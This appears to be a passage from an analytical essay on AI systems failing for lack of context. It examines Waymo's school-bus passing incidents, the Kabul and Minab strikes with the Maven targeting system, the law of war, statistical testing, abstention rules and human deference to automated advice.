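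The cars had recognised the bus and had a sensible rule about it, but they applied the rule at the wrong moment. This resembles Dreyfus's regress, in which every rule needs another rule for when to apply it. Waymo responded by adding such a rule, so that staying stopped for a bus that is loading now takes priority over getting out of its way. The company installed the update in all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17 and reported no collisions. But Austin's school district told the regulator that five more incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

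An incident on January 12, 2026, involved a different kind of error. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport-accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then queried a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The investigators have not yet determined a cause, although a trade-press headline said they had determined it was human error.

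Five human drivers passed the same bus. Austin's schools reported thousands of such violations that school year, and officials said people committed the vast majority (School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026)). But human drivers far outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its updated cars do better than people in these situations.

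In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better recognition would therefore fix only part of the problem.

### The 2021 strike in Kabul

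On August 29, 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Denning and Arquilla present the strike as an algorithm's failure. In their account, software that looks for suspicious patterns of movement tagged a car approaching the airport as a likely suicide bomber. The operator had a doubt but no time to resolve it, so the algorithm's classification decided the outcome.

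The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, gave a different explanation in November 2021. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. Intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, and American personnel followed such a car for about eight hours, interpreting its driver's errands as preparations for an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the missile hit his car in the courtyard of his home. Said's public account did not attribute the choice of car to an algorithm.

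These findings make the case weak evidence that machines cannot use context. People watched the car for hours, and context misled them, because after the warning about a white Corolla each ordinary stop seemed to confirm the threat. Said also reported that the drone video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, so at least one decisive fact was available, though the child would have been easy to miss at the time.

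### The 2026 strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Estimates of the toll range from about 120 children to more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that an ongoing US military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

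Later reports traced the error back to the US having classified the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. Just Security also traces the error to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the classification (Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly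 Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

AI played a large part in the campaign as a whole. Senior US officials said the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's language model Claude was built into Maven, which reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in selecting the school, and Semafor's sources blame people for the error.

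Public reporting does not establish:

- whether Maven or a language model proposed the school as a target or moved it up the list
- whether any AI system had access to the 2019 note or to recent images of the site
- whether anyone would have caught the error if there had been fewer targets to check.

The best-supported explanation is missing information. Even a very large model cannot infer that a building is now a school if it receives only the entry "naval facility". That information existed, however, and a system given both the old entry and a current image might have detected the conflict. Blaming either people or AI also overlooks the effect of speed. Software that adds nothing false to a target list may still cause harm if it lets planners approve targets faster than anyone can check the underlying data.

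### Why the law of war depends on the situation

Under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful usually depends on the situation, not only on what the target is. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks on fighters who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A classifier could correctly label the same soldier and rifle in three images, even though an attack might be lawful in only one of them.

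Whether a building is a lawful target also depends on circumstances. Under the Protocol, an object is a military target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become a target if an army uses it as a command post, and a naval building stops being one if it has become a school. If there is doubt about whether a school is in military use, the attacker must presume it is not. Even if the target is lawful, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts most of these rules in some form.

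A high score for recognising soldiers and buildings is therefore weak evidence that a system's targets are lawful. Lawfulness may depend on whether a soldier is injured or has raised a hand to surrender, or on whether a building changed tenants last month, and the image may not show these facts.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that targeting software turns such judgements into scores and thresholds, and that the pace then leaves commanders little time to question them. They also argue against speed as a legal excuse. An attacker must take every feasible precaution, so technology that makes more precautions feasible raises the standard. If a military can generate 1,000 targets a day, it can probably also check automatically whether a building has changed since someone last classified it.

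Supporters of AI targeting reply that better intelligence and more precise strikes protect civilians. This could be true, and an outdated map is as dangerous in a person's hands as in a machine's. Shoker and Dorsey answer that the public evidence of fewer civilian casualties is poor and disputed. They would require militaries to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law.

### Testing in the conditions of use

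Denning and Arquilla's most practical advice is to test a system under the conditions in which people will use it. The school-bus failures show that one such test is not enough. The feature that made Waymo's cars move out of the way had caused no such violations before the August release changed a different part of the software, so a test in July would have missed the problem.

Tests also have to be large. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to make that chance at most 0.05:

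(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A tester would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. The last row of the table of gun alerts requires fewer than one false alert per 700,000 camera-days. Showing this would take 2.1 million camera-days without a false alert, or 300 days with all 7,000 cameras. Missed guns are harder to measure because real guns rarely appear, so testers have to stage scenes with dummy weapons at different distances and in different light.

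At Kenwood, testing the software alone would not have revealed that enlarging an image could hide a cancellation. Shoker and Dorsey want tests to cover the model, data, screens, operators and chain of command together, at the speed people will really work. A school district could do this cheaply by issuing a test alert on an ordinary evening, cancelling it and recording who still tries to call the police.

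### Reporting the worst results

Encounters with school buses are a small part of driving, so an average over all driving would barely reflect how a car behaves around them. UrbanCars needs a separate score for its worst group for the same reason. Waymo could report violations per stopped school bus, and Omnilert could report false alerts and missed detections by lighting, distance and time of day.

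Such figures would also help settle a dispute over whether race played a part at Kenwood. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes it did. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers moving objects, not race or gender. But leaving race out of the input does not guarantee equal error rates, because skin tone and lighting can change how clearly a camera shows a hand and what it holds. Comparing false-alert rates between groups of students in similar conditions would test for bias directly.

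Worst-group figures need to come with the size of each group. If a system is right 90 percent of the time in each of ten groups, and a tester checks 20 cases per group, at least one group will score 80 percent or lower by chance in about three-quarters of such tests.

### Supplying what is missing, and declining to decide

Some of the simplest remedies pass existing information to the person who needs it. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that alert systems log cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. A similar system for Minab would show the date when someone last confirmed what each target was used for, and block targets whose date is too old. However, using more information can have drawbacks. Google might have found the nurse's request by searching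 the father's messages, but many people would object to that more than to the original error.

Faster information is not always better either. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the US Defense Department says new tools in Maven and an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an army exercise, but that figure doesn't measure accuracy. Meanwhile, the staff of the department's centre for protecting civilians fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

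When information is still missing, a system can decline to decide. If p is the probability that its preferred action is right, it should stop and ask when

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of asking

For a car near a school bus, a mistake could kill a child and asking causes only a short delay, so the car should ask unless it is almost certain. Waymo's car did ask in January, which shows that the rule also needs a safe way to handle the answer. Suppose the car had estimated a 90 percent probability that the signals were active, and that remote assistants are wrong 2 percent of the time (both figures are invented). After the answer "No", the probability would still be about 16 percent, far too high to drive past. The car could have stayed put and asked a second person.

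Letting a system decline to decide when it is uncertain works only if its uncertainty reflects its real chance of error. An outdated database entry looks as certain as a current one, so a rule based on when the entry was last checked would have been more useful at Minab than a model's own confidence.

### When human review works

Companies and governments usually offer human review as the main safeguard, but people often defer to the machine. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a generally reliable automated aid and some without one. Students with the aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events.

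Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but many experienced people still do. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent in the least experienced group and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent in the most experienced. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a related pattern in a 2024 study in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice slightly. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

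Time pressure probably makes deference worse. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. That is barely enough time to read an entry, let alone compare two satellite images. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours, but would need 500 hours at 30 minutes per target. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such conditions encourage deference, but they do not measure how often it happens in targeting.

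Kenwood shows that review can also work. Trained officials looked at the evidence and corrected the machine within two minutes. The trouble was that anyone who received the alert could restart the response. If each of 15 recipients has a 1 percent chance of wrongly calling the police, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14 percent

Sending alerts to more people makes it less likely that everyone overlooks a real gun. A district can keep much of that benefit if many people can see an alert but a designated reviewer must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, as the Lawyers' Committee proposes. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

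Two other changes address deference directly. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. But participants liked the most effective designs least. After Kabul, Said similarly recommended having someone in the room whose job is to question the team's conclusion.

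Organisations can also measure how often reviewers defer to the machine, instead of assuming that they judge independently. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray pictures and record how many the screeners catch. A school district or a military could also do the reverse, by adding harmless objects confidently labelled as threats to a practice queue and counting how many of the labels reviewers reject.
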